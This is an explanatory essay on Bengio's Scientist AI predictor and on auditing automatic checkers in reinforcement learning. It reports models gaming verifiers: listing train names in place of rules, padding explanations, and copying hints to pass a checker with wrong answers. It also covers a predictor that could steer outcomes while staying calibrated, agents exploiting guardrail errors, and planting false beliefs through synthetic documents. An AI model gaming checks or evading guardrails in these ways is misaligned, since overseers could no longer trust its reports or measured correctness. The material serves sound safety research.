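Comparing models' answers won't reveal a mistake they all learned from the same text. Another approach is to train on what people wrote without treating it as correct. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose such a system, called Scientist AI, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, launched the Montreal nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop it. The core of Scientist AI is a *predictor*, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the predictor might return 0.05 for "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030".

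### Storing who said what

The training data contain two kinds of record. A *factual observation* is a measured value, a program's output, or a proven statement. A *communication act* records that a named source wrote or said something, and where and when. Bengio and colleagues use the term *contextualization* for converting raw text into these records, and nearly all of the text becomes communication acts.

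For example, the Flat Earth Society's FAQ claims that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The dataset would record that the FAQ made this claim in 2025, and that record would be true. Whether the Earth accelerates upward is a separate yes-or-no question, and the dataset doesn't contain a direct answer to it. The predictor treats the answer as a *latent variable*, a hidden quantity whose probability it has to infer.

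A false claim used as a label is a wrong label, but the record that someone made the claim is correct. The predictor still has to work out how much the claim is worth as evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the answer:

$$\frac{P(X \mid \text{evidence})}{P(\text{not } X \mid \text{evidence})} = \frac{P(X)}{P(\text{not } X)} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid X)}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{not } X)}$$

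Suppose $X$ is the claim that a town's tap water contains too much lead, with an initial probability of 20%, or odds of 0.25. A newspaper and a blog both claim that $X$ is true, and then a test kit reads "below the limit". The three pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether $X$ is true.

| Evidence | Its chance if $X$ is true | Its chance if $X$ is false | Odds of $X$ afterwards | Probability of $X$ afterwards |
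|---|---|---|---|---|
| The newspaper claims $X$ | 60% | 20% | 0.75 | 43% |
| The blog claims $X$ | 50% | 25% | 1.5 | 60% |
| The kit reads "below the limit" | 10% | 90% | 0.17 | 14% |

Both written sources support $X$, so a label based on them would be "true", but the predictor should answer 14%. The dataset stores the kit's reading, not the amount of lead in the water, so the calculation can allow for the kit's errors. The predictor would also have to learn how reliable each source is, for instance from how often measurements confirmed or refuted the newspaper's earlier claims.

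### A posterior as the training target

Statisticians call the probability of a statement before the evidence its *prior* and the probability after it the *posterior*. The predictor's target is the posterior for every statement $y$ that a user might ask about, given any assumptions $x$:

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

$D_n$ is the dataset of $n$ records. The prior $P_0$ covers causal models, programs that describe what influences what. The researchers want the prior to favour shorter programs. Training minimises an objective $J$ that is zero only when every answer equals the posterior. The paper states this as a requirement but doesn't give a formula for $J$.

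A second model, the *explainer*, proposes latent statements that might be relevant to a question, and the predictor assigns probabilities to them. Suppose a user asks whether blood tests will find raised lead levels in the town's children. The explainer might propose "the water contains too much lead". Say the predictor gives that statement a 14% chance of being true, and puts the chance of raised levels at 50% if it is true and 5% if it is false. The combined answer is then about 11%. The user can also read the proposed statements as an explanation.

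The explainer also affects what the predictor learns. Whenever the data contain a source claiming $X$, the explainer must include "$X$ is true" among the possible explanations of why the source wrote it, alongside competing explanations such as the author's group having a false belief. Training then adjusts the probability of $X$ itself, even if no record states $X$ as a fact.

An ordinary language model learns to continue text as its authors would, including authors who lie or pursue their own goals. The predictor is supposed to explain their words instead, so it wouldn't start from a pretrained language model.

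### Keeping consequences out of training

The second main requirement is *consequence-invariance*, which means that the predictor's objective, its updates and the choice among its saved versions must never depend on the effects of people receiving its answers. A counterfactual oracle achieves something similar by hiding from people the answers that are scored. The Scientist AI predictor would instead train only on existing records, like the forecasters trained on news archives.

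Bengio and colleagues illustrate the danger with a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step. Its chance of moving up equals the probability the predictor announces, within limits of 25% and 75%, so any announcement between these limits is correct. A predictor with the goal of keeping the number near 5 could announce 75% whenever it was below 5 and 25% whenever it was above, and its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated.

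The formal requirement uses symmetry. If swapping up and down produces a world that was equally likely beforehand, a consequence-invariant predictor must treat the two worlds alike. A predictor that announces 75% when the number is at 3 must then announce 25% when it is at −3, which pushes the number away from 5. The researchers prove that the posterior has this symmetry. They can't expect a half-trained predictor to have it, so they require only that training treat mirror-image predictors alike. They also point out a gap in the rule, which permits a predictor that always pushes the number towards 0 because such a predictor is symmetric.

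The predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers. For the bank in the earlier example, it could work out that announcing 10%, 60% or 90% would each prove correct. The *scaffold*, ordinary code around the predictor, then chooses which answer to release using explicit rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the least harmful answer.

If people record what happened after an answer, the record can enter the next predictor's training data as an ordinary observation. But a company would violate the requirement by keeping whichever predictor its customers liked best, even if it never changed the training objective.

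### The argument for accuracy

An accurate predictor, in the paper's sense, comes close to the posterior, which can itself be wrong. Every record in the data is true, so it makes sense to condition on all of them at once, even when the sources contradict each other.

Facts explain testimony better than habits of speech do. If a chemical compound has a certain property, that one fact explains claims in many papers, patents and languages. A model without the fact would need a separate explanation for each claim. The researchers therefore expect the posterior to favour causal models that contain facts about the world.

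Finally, with enough computation, confident errors should become rare. With a tolerance of 10%, the predictor fails on a question if it answers above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. Bengio and colleagues prove that the share of such failures shrinks to zero during training. The proof is only a few lines long because it assumes that the predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all the questions it will receive, which is the hardest part of the accuracy claim to establish for a real network.

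The argument also assumes that the prior includes a correct model of the world, that the data eventually reveal all that observation can reveal about that model, and that the predictor understands statements as its users do. The researchers say developers should test the assumptions about facts and meaning in any system they build.

Even a predictor that meets this standard might not report everything its network represents. It could answer 50% to a question while its hidden layers contain the solution, and it would still count as cautious. A summary of a talk by Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, puts it this way: the system may withhold knowledge, but it won't lie. ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.)

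### The argument for safety

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a designated harm if the answer is released and if it isn't. This check is called the *guardrail*. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the scaffold withholds the answer.

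The guardrail measures how much an answer raises the log-odds of harm, where the log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If an answer raises the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, the log-odds rise by 0.70, so a scaffold with a limit of 0.5 withholds the answer.

This protection fails if the predictor underestimates the harm from its own answers, because it will then pass its own check. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if, over its whole deployment behind the guardrail, it raises the log-odds of the harm by more than a set limit compared with never answering.

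To bound the chance that training produces one, they sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their value of $J$. The central result, Theorem 5.26, then says that at every step of training,

$$P(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training increases this share within a band. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band before training, and training makes dangerous predictors up to 1,000 times as common within a band, the chance that training produces one is at most one in a million.

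The theorem doesn't show that either number is small. If training makes dangerous predictors a billion times as common, the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing. The proof only averages over the bands. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can compute the two numbers directly, and sampling random networks wouldn't help much, because an untrained network almost never has the low loss of a trained one. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute a claim that they are rare, but tests couldn't establish that claim.

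The theorem also measures harm by the posterior rather than by what would actually happen, so a predictor that causes a hazard can still count as safe if the data give no hint of that hazard. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes, misuse, groups of interacting predictors, or agents built around a predictor.

Even a perfect predictor requires the further assumption that answers which pass the guardrail individually are safe together. A thousand answers that each raise the log-odds of a harm by 0.01 could together raise them by 10, increasing its probability from one in 10,000 to 69%.

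### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

The argument covers harms that require many errors that fit together. In the paper's example, the predictor serves as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 initially healthy users. The chatbot would have to influence each user gradually, and the predictor would have to misjudge, say, 100 messages per user. If 1% of predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is $0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$.

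An appendix makes a similar argument with geometry. In an idealised case, a predictor's errors point in a random direction in a space where only some dimensions matter for the harm. If 100 of 10,000 dimensions matter, on average 1% of the total squared error falls in those 100. By the paper's formula, the chance that at least 10% does is below $10^{-313}$.

Training could still select for these rare predictors if it rewarded them. Consequence-invariance removes the most direct reward, and the researchers argue that any remaining bias toward them would have to be accidental.

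However, a network's errors are rarely independent. For example, when Yue and Vance's grader rejected eleven of twelve former capitals, the answerer learned to avoid nearly all of them. Suppose one predictor in 1,000 has never learned that gradual flattery can harm people. That predictor would make all 10,000 errors for the same reason, so at least one predictor in 1,000 would be dangerous, no matter how many messages the harm required.

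Bengio and colleagues don't assume independence in the theorem, and they accept that their geometric estimate can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss. They require training to include enough questions about harm for a blind spot to raise the loss. This should help with blind spots that the training questions reveal, but the theorem uses the worst band, whatever its loss. A blind spot that is common in a high-loss band therefore weakens the guarantee even if training would eventually correct it. A refined version in the appendix suits this case better because it weights each band by how often training ends up there.

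### What "true" means when the evidence is testimony

In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in April 2026, Bengio said that for most topics, such as history, psychology and what people want, the data contain only what people have claimed. A latent variable labelled "$X$ is true" might come to mean "educated people accept $X$", since either meaning would explain most of the testimony. The same problem arises when a probe finds an imitation of truth inside a model.

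The paper's reply is that the variable's meaning comes from everything it has to explain. "$X$ is true" must fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions, measurements and claims by many writers. A variable with a different hidden meaning would fit some of these badly and need a longer description. Where the evidence doesn't settle the meaning, the predictor should be uncertain. This reply is convincing for chemistry, where measurements are plentiful, but weaker where people's claims are consistent with each other and few measurements bear on them.

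An experiment on ordinary language models suggests that truth can lose its advantage when errors are consistent. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then measured how the models split probability between the correct solution and all the wrong ones that the error generator could produce. A model that only reproduced the training frequencies would give the correct solution 50%.

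With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0%. When the errors all followed one false rule, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on model size. Most of the shortfall below 50% occurred because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. But with one false rule of another kind, which changed only the first multiplication, the correct solution got 55.6%. Two further experiments failed to show that models favor the truth because it has a shorter description.

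These models had no sources to compare and no separate records for facts, and their objective was different, so the results don't refute the Scientist AI proposal. They do show that the link between short descriptions and truth needs testing. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the predictor about the same claim as a fact and as something a person said, then checking whether the answers differ where they should.

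### Who decides what counts as an observation

The paper sets requirements for contextualization but gives no complete algorithm for it. Its cautious default is to treat anything other than a direct measurement, a program's output or a proven statement as a communication act. But the designers may also assign a factual meaning to some scientific statements, so they partly decide where the boundary between claims and facts lies.

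Published examples differ on whether scientific conclusions count as facts or as communication acts. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement. Bengio and colleagues treat published scientific theories as communication acts, so that the predictor can doubt the current consensus.

Mistakes at this boundary are more harmful than false testimony, because the posterior treats a factual record as certain. If the conversion stored "the lead level is below the limit" as a fact instead of the kit's reading, the probability of $X$ would fall to zero, and no later evidence could raise it. Most measurements also reach a dataset through somebody's report, which may be mistaken or fraudulent. The researchers expect such errors to be rare. They recommend checking the data for suspicious observations and withholding more answers when in doubt.

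### Can a network approximate the posterior?

Nobody can calculate the exact posterior over all statements, so a network will only approximate it. The researchers reply that the scaffold can leave a margin for error. If the limit on a risk is 10% and the predictor is never wrong by more than 3 percentage points, the scaffold can require an estimate below 7%. But choosing the margin requires knowing the size of the error, and there is no exact answer to measure it against. In the interview, Bengio said that the system would also estimate how reliable its answers were and reject questions it could not answer reliably.

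Bengio also described how a capable agent trained against the predictor could find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves, because neural networks always make some mistakes. A developer who used the predictor as a grader would give the answerer the same incentive to exploit its mistakes.

### Errors that sources share

Storing claims as evidence helps against shared errors only if the predictor accounts for the sources' dependence on each other. Suppose ten blogs, instead of one, claim that the town's water contains too much lead. If the predictor treats them as independent, the evidence in the table gives $X$ a probability of 99%. But if all ten copied the newspaper, they add no evidence, and the correct probability is 8%.

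Ordinary training handles such repetition badly. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents supporting a single false claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. In one case, the claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F. The model often applied such claims in related tasks, and kept most of them even when told in a prompt that its training had included something false. Claims that blatantly contradicted basic knowledge, such as a different law of gravity, took hold less firmly.

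All 40,000 documents came from one automated process, though they looked like separate papers, news articles and textbooks. Under a good posterior, they would count as roughly one source, but the predictor would have to infer the connection from their content and metadata.

Bengio's answer for the flat Earth is that the other evidence about the planet makes a shared false belief the better explanation for the claim. This works because there is so much other evidence. If 95 of 100 sources repeat a claim that nobody has tested, "it is true and they know it" and "it is a shared myth" can predict those records equally well. The posterior then depends on how plausible the two explanations were beforehand, and it may favour the wrong one. The researchers accept this because a predictor that is honest in their sense can still be wrong when its data are wrong.

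### Criticism and the missing experiments

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post about an earlier version of the design, argues that no system can learn what causes what without acting or making causal assumptions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects. The design in the 2026 paper includes that assumption. Its dataset would also include experiments people have already performed, and so the results of many actions. The scaffold or the users would have to choose any new experiments.

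The post also objects that training on human writing brings back the imitation of possibly malicious characters. Contextualization directly addresses this, but nobody has published a test of whether it works. LawZero's research page lists no experiment with a trained predictor. When the chipmaker Nvidia donated computing resources in July 2026, LawZero (2026) called them essential for training and evaluating core parts of the system at scale. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still said that researchers were building the system.

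As a cheaper first experiment, Bengio and colleagues suggest further training an existing language model with their objective and contextualized data. This wouldn't meet their requirement to train from scratch, but it could show whether the method makes a model more accurate or safer than ordinary training does.

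## Audits held out from the automatic checker

LawZero is still building its predictor, and for now most developers rely on automatic checkers, which take little enough compute to score every answer in training. An *accepted error* is a wrong answer that the checker passes. *Held-out verification* uses the checker to supply the reward and holds back an *audit*, an independent and more reliable check that covers a sample of the answers using information the checker doesn't have.

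*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) gives a small example with 20 programs, 16 of them wrong. A deliberately faulty checker, which ran only the visible tests and accepted printed text as a result, passed all 16 wrong programs. A version with hidden tests rejected all 16 and still passed the four correct programs.

Real checkers have similar gaps. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies and reports that for 28.5% of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, an automated attacker found a fix that was known to be incorrect but passed the tests. Some model judges approved a response that was only a colon. Checkers that match answers by fixed rules mostly make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct answers. In one sample of 226,000 answers that such checkers had rejected, 38.5% were correct.

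### Measuring, choosing and correcting

A developer can use an audit to measure a model, to choose between models, or to correct training. These uses pass very different amounts of information about the audit into the model.

A held-out audit does not influence training as long as nobody acts on the result. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained on medical questions with another model as judge. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel on 76–82% of verdicts. The model trained with it improved on a separate medical benchmark until step 200, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450. With a judge that agreed with the panel 92% of the time, the benchmark score was still rising when training ended.

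A developer who sees the decline will probably keep the version from step 200. Training never rewarded the model for its benchmark score, but the choice of version now depends on it. Picking one of 18 saved versions passes on very little information, at most $\log_2 18 \approx 4.2$ bits, but it still biases the measurement. Suppose 20 versions are all right 80% of the time, and an audit checks 100 answers from each. The luckiest version will score about 87%, so the developer needs a fresh audit to learn how good the chosen version is. Repeating the choice over hundreds of training runs would amount to a slow kind of training, because the developer would keep versions that happen to exploit the audit's mistakes. Changing the training data after each disappointing audit would have the same effect.

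Using audit results to correct the model passes the most information from the audit into training. The training program receives a verdict on each audited answer and updates the model accordingly. The audit then becomes part of the reward, and the model can learn the audit's mistakes just as it learned the checker's. Testing whether the correction worked requires another audit that training hasn't used.

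### Listing trains instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 logic puzzles about trains to show how much a held-out test can reveal. In each puzzle, the model is given descriptions of some trains and their cars, told which trains go east and which go west, and asked for a short general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Many differently worded rules can be right, so the automatic checker tests only whether the rule sorts the given trains correctly. A model can therefore pass without finding a general rule, by answering "train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east" and so on.

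The held-out test renames the objects. For example, train 0 becomes train 1 and its car gets a new name, but the car stays red. The new puzzle is logically equivalent to the old one, so a real rule still sorts the trains correctly, while an answer that just lists the old names fails. Helff and colleagues apply both checks to the same answer and count it as a shortcut if it passes only with the original names. They don't need to see the model's reasoning or parameters.

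The table gives results for the 250 hardest puzzles. The OpenAI models date from 2024 and 2025, and Olmo is a family of open models.

| Model | Passed both checks | Passed only with the original names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 of 250 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 of 250 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 of 250 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 of 250 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 of 250 |
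| Olmo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 of 250 |
| Olmo-3 32B | 2% | 0 of 250 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 of 250 |

The original checker alone would have passed GPT-5 nano on about 77% of these puzzles and GPT-5 on about 50%, ranking the weaker model first. Some answers also disguised the list as a rule. One from GPT-5 amounted to "a train goes east if it has car 0_1, or car 1_1, or …", naming one car from each eastbound train.

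Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which means training on an automatic checker's verdicts. The eight models they believe were trained without RLVR took no shortcuts. This comparison is only suggestive, because they had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and two Olmo-3 models trained with RLVR took no shortcuts either. Olmo-3.1, which had more RLVR training, took 13 across all 1,000 puzzles.

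Their controlled experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps with identical settings, except that one was rewarded by the original checker and the other by the check with renamed objects. They scored both copies with both checks. In the copy rewarded by the original checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The original checker's score then kept rising while the renamed-object score levelled off, and by step 500 the gap between them was about 3.5 points out of 10. In the copy rewarded by the renamed-object check, the gap stayed near zero. So the weaker checker caused the shortcuts, at least in a model of this size on this kind of puzzle.

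Once the renaming check is used to compute the reward, it is no longer held out, and it closes only one loophole. A model could still describe each eastbound train by the colours and lengths of all its cars and join the descriptions with "or". That answer would pass the check under any renaming, but it would not be the general rule that the puzzle requires.

### How reward rises while correctness falls

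Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training on a faulty checker makes a model worse. They sort answers into three groups:

- *Correct answers*, which the checker accepts. The model gives one with probability $p_G$.
- *Accepted errors*, which are wrong but pass the checker. The model gives one with probability $p_H$.
- *Rejected answers*, which are wrong and fail.

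They assume that the checker never rejects a correct answer. The average reward is then the share of answers accepted, $p = p_G + p_H$. If $q$ is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, correctness is

$$p_G = p\,(1-q)$$

Suppose the checker never rejects a correct answer. It accepts 70% of a model's answers, and 40% of those are wrong, so the model is right 42% of the time. After more training, the checker accepts 90% of the answers, but 70% of those are wrong. The reward has risen by 20 points, while the share of correct answers has fallen to 27%.

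In general, correctness falls whenever $p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$, where a dot marks the rate of change. The right side is the gain from the checker accepting more answers, and the left side is the loss from a larger share of accepted answers being wrong. If $p$ and $q$ each rise by one percentage point from their starting values in the example, the gain is 0.6 points and the loss is 0.7, so correctness falls slightly.

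Correct answers and accepted errors earn the same reward, so the share of errors would not grow under the formula for ideal training that Shapira and colleagues use. The formula multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded answers by the same factor. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) calls this ideal case a filter. But real training takes small steps, and each step changes parameters that all answers share. Moya and colleagues identify two ways this can favour errors.

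Training can favor wrong answers that the checker accepts in two ways. First, common answers get more reinforcement. If an accepted error starts out likelier than the correct answer, training reinforces it more often and its lead grows. Second, the features that separate correct answers from rejected ones may be even more typical of accepted errors. For instance, if passing answers tend to look polished, training makes the model's answers more polished, which may help a polished mistake more than a plain correct answer. This second effect can also hold errors back.

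In simulations where the checker initially accepted two-thirds of answers, the trend in correctness depended heavily on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. When that share was 10%, correctness rose throughout. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. The reward increased in all three cases.

### Why the training record cannot show which accepted answers are wrong

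Moya and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee finding the accepted errors from the training record, even if the record includes every question, answer, verdict and parameter. Their proof compares two possible worlds.

1. Divide the accepted answers into two groups, X and Y. In world A, the answers in X are correct and those in Y are wrong. In world B it is the other way round. The checker accepts both groups in both worlds.
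2. Start training in both worlds with the same model, the same questions and the same random numbers. The model gives the same first answer in each.
3. The checker's verdict depends on the answer, not on which world it is in. It therefore gives the same reward, and the program makes the same update.
4. The two models are still identical, so the next answer, reward and update are identical too. The same holds at every later step, and the two records never differ.
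5. Anyone who judges an accepted answer from the record alone must reach the same verdict in both worlds. The answer is correct in one and wrong in the other, so the verdict is wrong in one of them.

Guessing at random doesn't help, because the chances of error in the two worlds add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. Longer training doesn't help either, since it only adds entries that are the same in both worlds. A similar comparison between a world where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong shows that we can't even tell from the record whether any accepted answers are wrong.

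The argument also applies to attempts to fix the problem without finding the errors. An update that makes wrong answers rarer in world A makes correct answers rarer in world B. So a penalty for straying from the starting model, a common safeguard, can't guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers.

The proof depends on both worlds being possible as far as the developer knows. In practice, people know a lot about their tasks. Anyone who reads a list of train names can see that it isn't a rule, which rules out the world where the list counts as correct. Such knowledge can let a monitor succeed on many tasks. The proof is most relevant to questions where nobody has that knowledge, which are also the questions where people most want truthful answers.

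### Correcting training with audited answers

An audit shows whether one accepted answer is correct, which rules out every possible world where that answer has the other label. Moya and colleagues use these labels to change the training updates.

Let $g$ be the direction in which a change of parameters raises acceptance fastest, which is the direction ordinary training follows. Let $h$ be the direction that makes accepted errors more likely fastest, estimated from the audits. The obvious correction is to subtract some of $h$ from each update. The trouble is that correct answers depend on the same parameters, so they may become rarer too. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of $h$ that lies along $g$ before subtracting:

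$$u = -\lambda\left(h - \frac{g \cdot h}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\, g\right)$$

$\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction $u$. To first order, $u$ does not change how many answers the checker accepts, so any probability $u$ takes from accepted errors must go to correct answers.

In a two-parameter model with $g = (1, 0)$ and $h = (0.6, 0.2)$, subtracting $h$ lowers accepted errors by 0.40 per unit of strength but also lowers correct answers by 0.20. The corrected direction, $(0, -0.2)$, lowers errors by 0.04 and raises correct answers by 0.04. Because it reduces errors only a tenth as much per unit of strength, it needs a larger $\lambda$.

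The guarantee requires correctly labelled audits that cover all the accepted errors the model produces, or at least yield a direction that works against the ones they miss. The correction must also stay stronger than the ordinary reward's push towards errors as the model changes. Under these conditions, the share of errors among accepted answers falls towards a level no higher than $D/(4\lambda\kappa)$, where $D$ is an upper bound on the push towards errors and $\kappa$ measures how effective the correction is. With $D = 0.2$ and $\lambda\kappa = 1$, this limit is 5%. The theorem assumes perfectly smooth training with exact averages, which real training only approximates.

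Auditing every answer would defeat the purpose of an automatic checker, so the developer can audit a random sample instead. If each accepted answer has a one-in-four chance of being audited, each error found counts as four. On average, this weighting gives the same $h$ as auditing everything, provided that each accepted answer has a known, nonzero chance of being audited.

### A test with twelve digits

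Moya and colleagues tested the correction on a very small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. Each question gives six digits and a table for replacing each digit with a pair, so the right answer has twelve digits. The checker checks only the last two. Each question also includes a hint with mistakes in its first ten digits and the correct last two, so a model that copies the hint passes the checker with a wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that would fail the check.

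Reinforcement learning then ran for 20 rounds and 320 answers. The table gives averages over five runs, measured on new questions.

| Training | Accepted by the checker | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Checker only | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Every accepted answer audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Half audited | 99.1% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
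| A quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

The checker accepted about 99% of answers after each of the four kinds of training. A developer who saw only that number couldn't have distinguished the model that was right 97% of the time from the one that was right 2% of the time. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took 72 audits per run, compared with about 293 for all of them.

Removing the part of $h$ along $g$ mattered less than the theory might suggest. With full audits, subtracting $h$ directly led to 98.4% correct answers, slightly more than the 97.2% when that part was removed first. Removing it did speed up early improvement, with 85% correct after five rounds compared with about 66% for subtracting $h$ directly.

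This was an easy case for audits. The model could already solve the task, almost every accepted error came from the same trick, the audit labels were perfect, and more than half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. If only 1% had been wrong, 72 audits would have found fewer than one error on average.

### How many audits it takes

If a share $w$ of accepted answers is wrong, the chance that $n$ random audits miss every error is $(1-w)^n$.

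| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | Chance that 50 audits find no error | Audits needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 5% | 8% | 59 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |

Fifty audits of answers the checker accepted will almost certainly find an error if 10% of those answers are wrong, but will probably find none if 1% are. If all 50 audited answers are correct, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 5.8% of accepted answers are wrong.

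A clean audit also goes out of date as training continues. In the training run by Helff and colleagues, the shortcuts became noticeable only around step 250, so an audit at step 200 would have found little. Gupta and Joshi report that checkers' error rates shift as the model improves, and recommend measuring those rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training.

Knowing which questions are likely to have wrong answers can save many audits. Suppose 1% of accepted answers are wrong, but all the errors are in a tenth of the questions. The error rate among those questions is 10%, so 50 audits there have a 99.5% chance of finding an error. The developer still has to audit some of the other answers, in case they contain errors too. If each of them has a 2% chance of being audited, an error found there counts 50 times in the correction, so the chance selection of one wrong answer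 can greatly change an update.

How long auditing takes depends mostly on whether a program or an expert does it. In Wang's experiments with school mathematics, a run of 200 steps produced 12,800 answers, so auditing a quarter of them would mean 3,200 audits. A program with a longer set of tests could do that easily, but an expert who needed ten minutes for each would take more than 500 hours.

Occasional checks against the truth may not be enough to correct for a faulty checker. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker accepted wrong answers that had a particular feature. When the feature was the word "python", accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Using a perfect checker at every tenth step helped where the damage was milder, but preventing a collapse like this required one at every second step. Even then, the model kept producing the feature.

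### Checkers compared with an exact answer

Audits of ordinary tasks leave some doubt about how good an answer truly is. Two 2026 studies removed that doubt by choosing tasks where a program can calculate every answer's true score.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain decisions by access-control policies, the rules that allow or block actions by users or programs. Each decision depends on ten features, such as the user's role. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can compute exactly which features mattered. The true score rewards an explanation for naming those features and no others.

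The model's true score before reinforcement learning was 0.731. Training on the exact score raised it to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. The researchers then tried a checker that tested only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision. Naming extra features never lowers the score under that rule, and the model learned to pad its explanations. One explanation named eight features when only three mattered. The checker gave a score of 0.940, but the true score had fallen to 0.667.

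Before any training, each checker was tested to see how often it rated the worse of two explanations higher. The checker that the model later learned to exploit made this mistake 21% of the time. A checker that looked only at whether the explanation stated the right decision made it 50% of the time, no better than chance. This second checker failed differently in training, because it passed nearly every explanation and the model learned nothing from 137 of 150 steps.

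For the same rate of ranking mistakes, checkers that were too generous did 2.3 times as much damage as those that were too strict, and 3.2 times as much in a second set of runs, though both figures are very uncertain. The exploited checker lowered the model's score by 0.218 on average in the original runs, but by only 0.017 to 0.096 in ten runs with other software and settings. Using a language model as the judge did no measurable harm. It had preferred the worse explanation only 9% of the time, and the model trained on its verdicts ended with a score of 0.865, compared with an average of 0.871 for training on the exact score.

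Li and colleagues used single-digit multiplication, with 64 problems and 100 possible answers, a task small enough that they could calculate the probability of every answer. For each problem, their checker accepted the correct product and two wrong answers, one that was the same for all 64 problems and one that was different for each.

One repair made the checker reject the shared wrong answer, and another made it reject all the separate ones. Each repair removed 64 accepted errors, so they would score the same on a count of the checker's mistakes. After training, the model was right 98.7% of the time with the shared error removed and 90.9% with the separate errors removed. With larger training steps, the difference grew from 8 percentage points to 38. The checker's reward was at least 0.973 in every case.

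The explanation resembles the one Wilson and colleagues give for majority votes. When every problem rewards the same wrong answer, all the updates push the model towards it, but when only one problem accepts a wrong answer, the other 63 push against it. An audit should therefore record how many errors the model makes and which ones it repeats from question to question. Auditing a random sample of the model's answers helps, because errors appear in proportion to how often the model makes them, whereas a list of the checker's bugs gives each bug equal weight. The model here had only about 100,000 parameters, and nobody has yet measured the effect in a large one.

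### Answers nobody can audit

Some answers cannot be audited, because no expert can judge them and no later event will settle them. The guarantee from Moya and colleagues doesn't cover these answers. The argument about two worlds still applies to them, since audits of other answers leave both possibilities open.

Correcting the errors that people can audit might still reduce the rest. In one simulation, the audits always covered the same part of the possible answers. When that part was large, nearly all accepted errors disappeared, including those outside it, but when it was small, errors stayed common. However, the unaudited answers were of the same kind as the audited ones, whereas questions that experts can't judge differ from those they can. Training with easy labelled questions has had mixed results, so it is unclear how far a correction would carry over. A model might also learn to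 be correct on auditable topics and to satisfy the checker on all others, and the corrected training would not discourage this.

If auditors choose which of the auditable answers to check only after the model has answered, the model can't treat audited and unaudited ones differently. Counterfactual oracles use a late random draw for the same reason. Choosing late also gives models that reason about their grader less opportunity to exploit it, because they can't tell which answers someone will audit.

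### Audits that share the checker's mistakes

If an audit passes the same wrong answers as the checker, the developer will record them as correct. Suppose 20% of the answers the checker accepts are wrong. An audit that misses a tenth of these errors at random would put the error rate at 18%. An audit that relies on the same faulty textbook as the checker might miss half of them and put the rate at 10%. Using the second audit to correct training would also reinforce the mistakes it shares with the checker, because training would steer the model away from only the errors the audit catches and treat the rest as correct answers.

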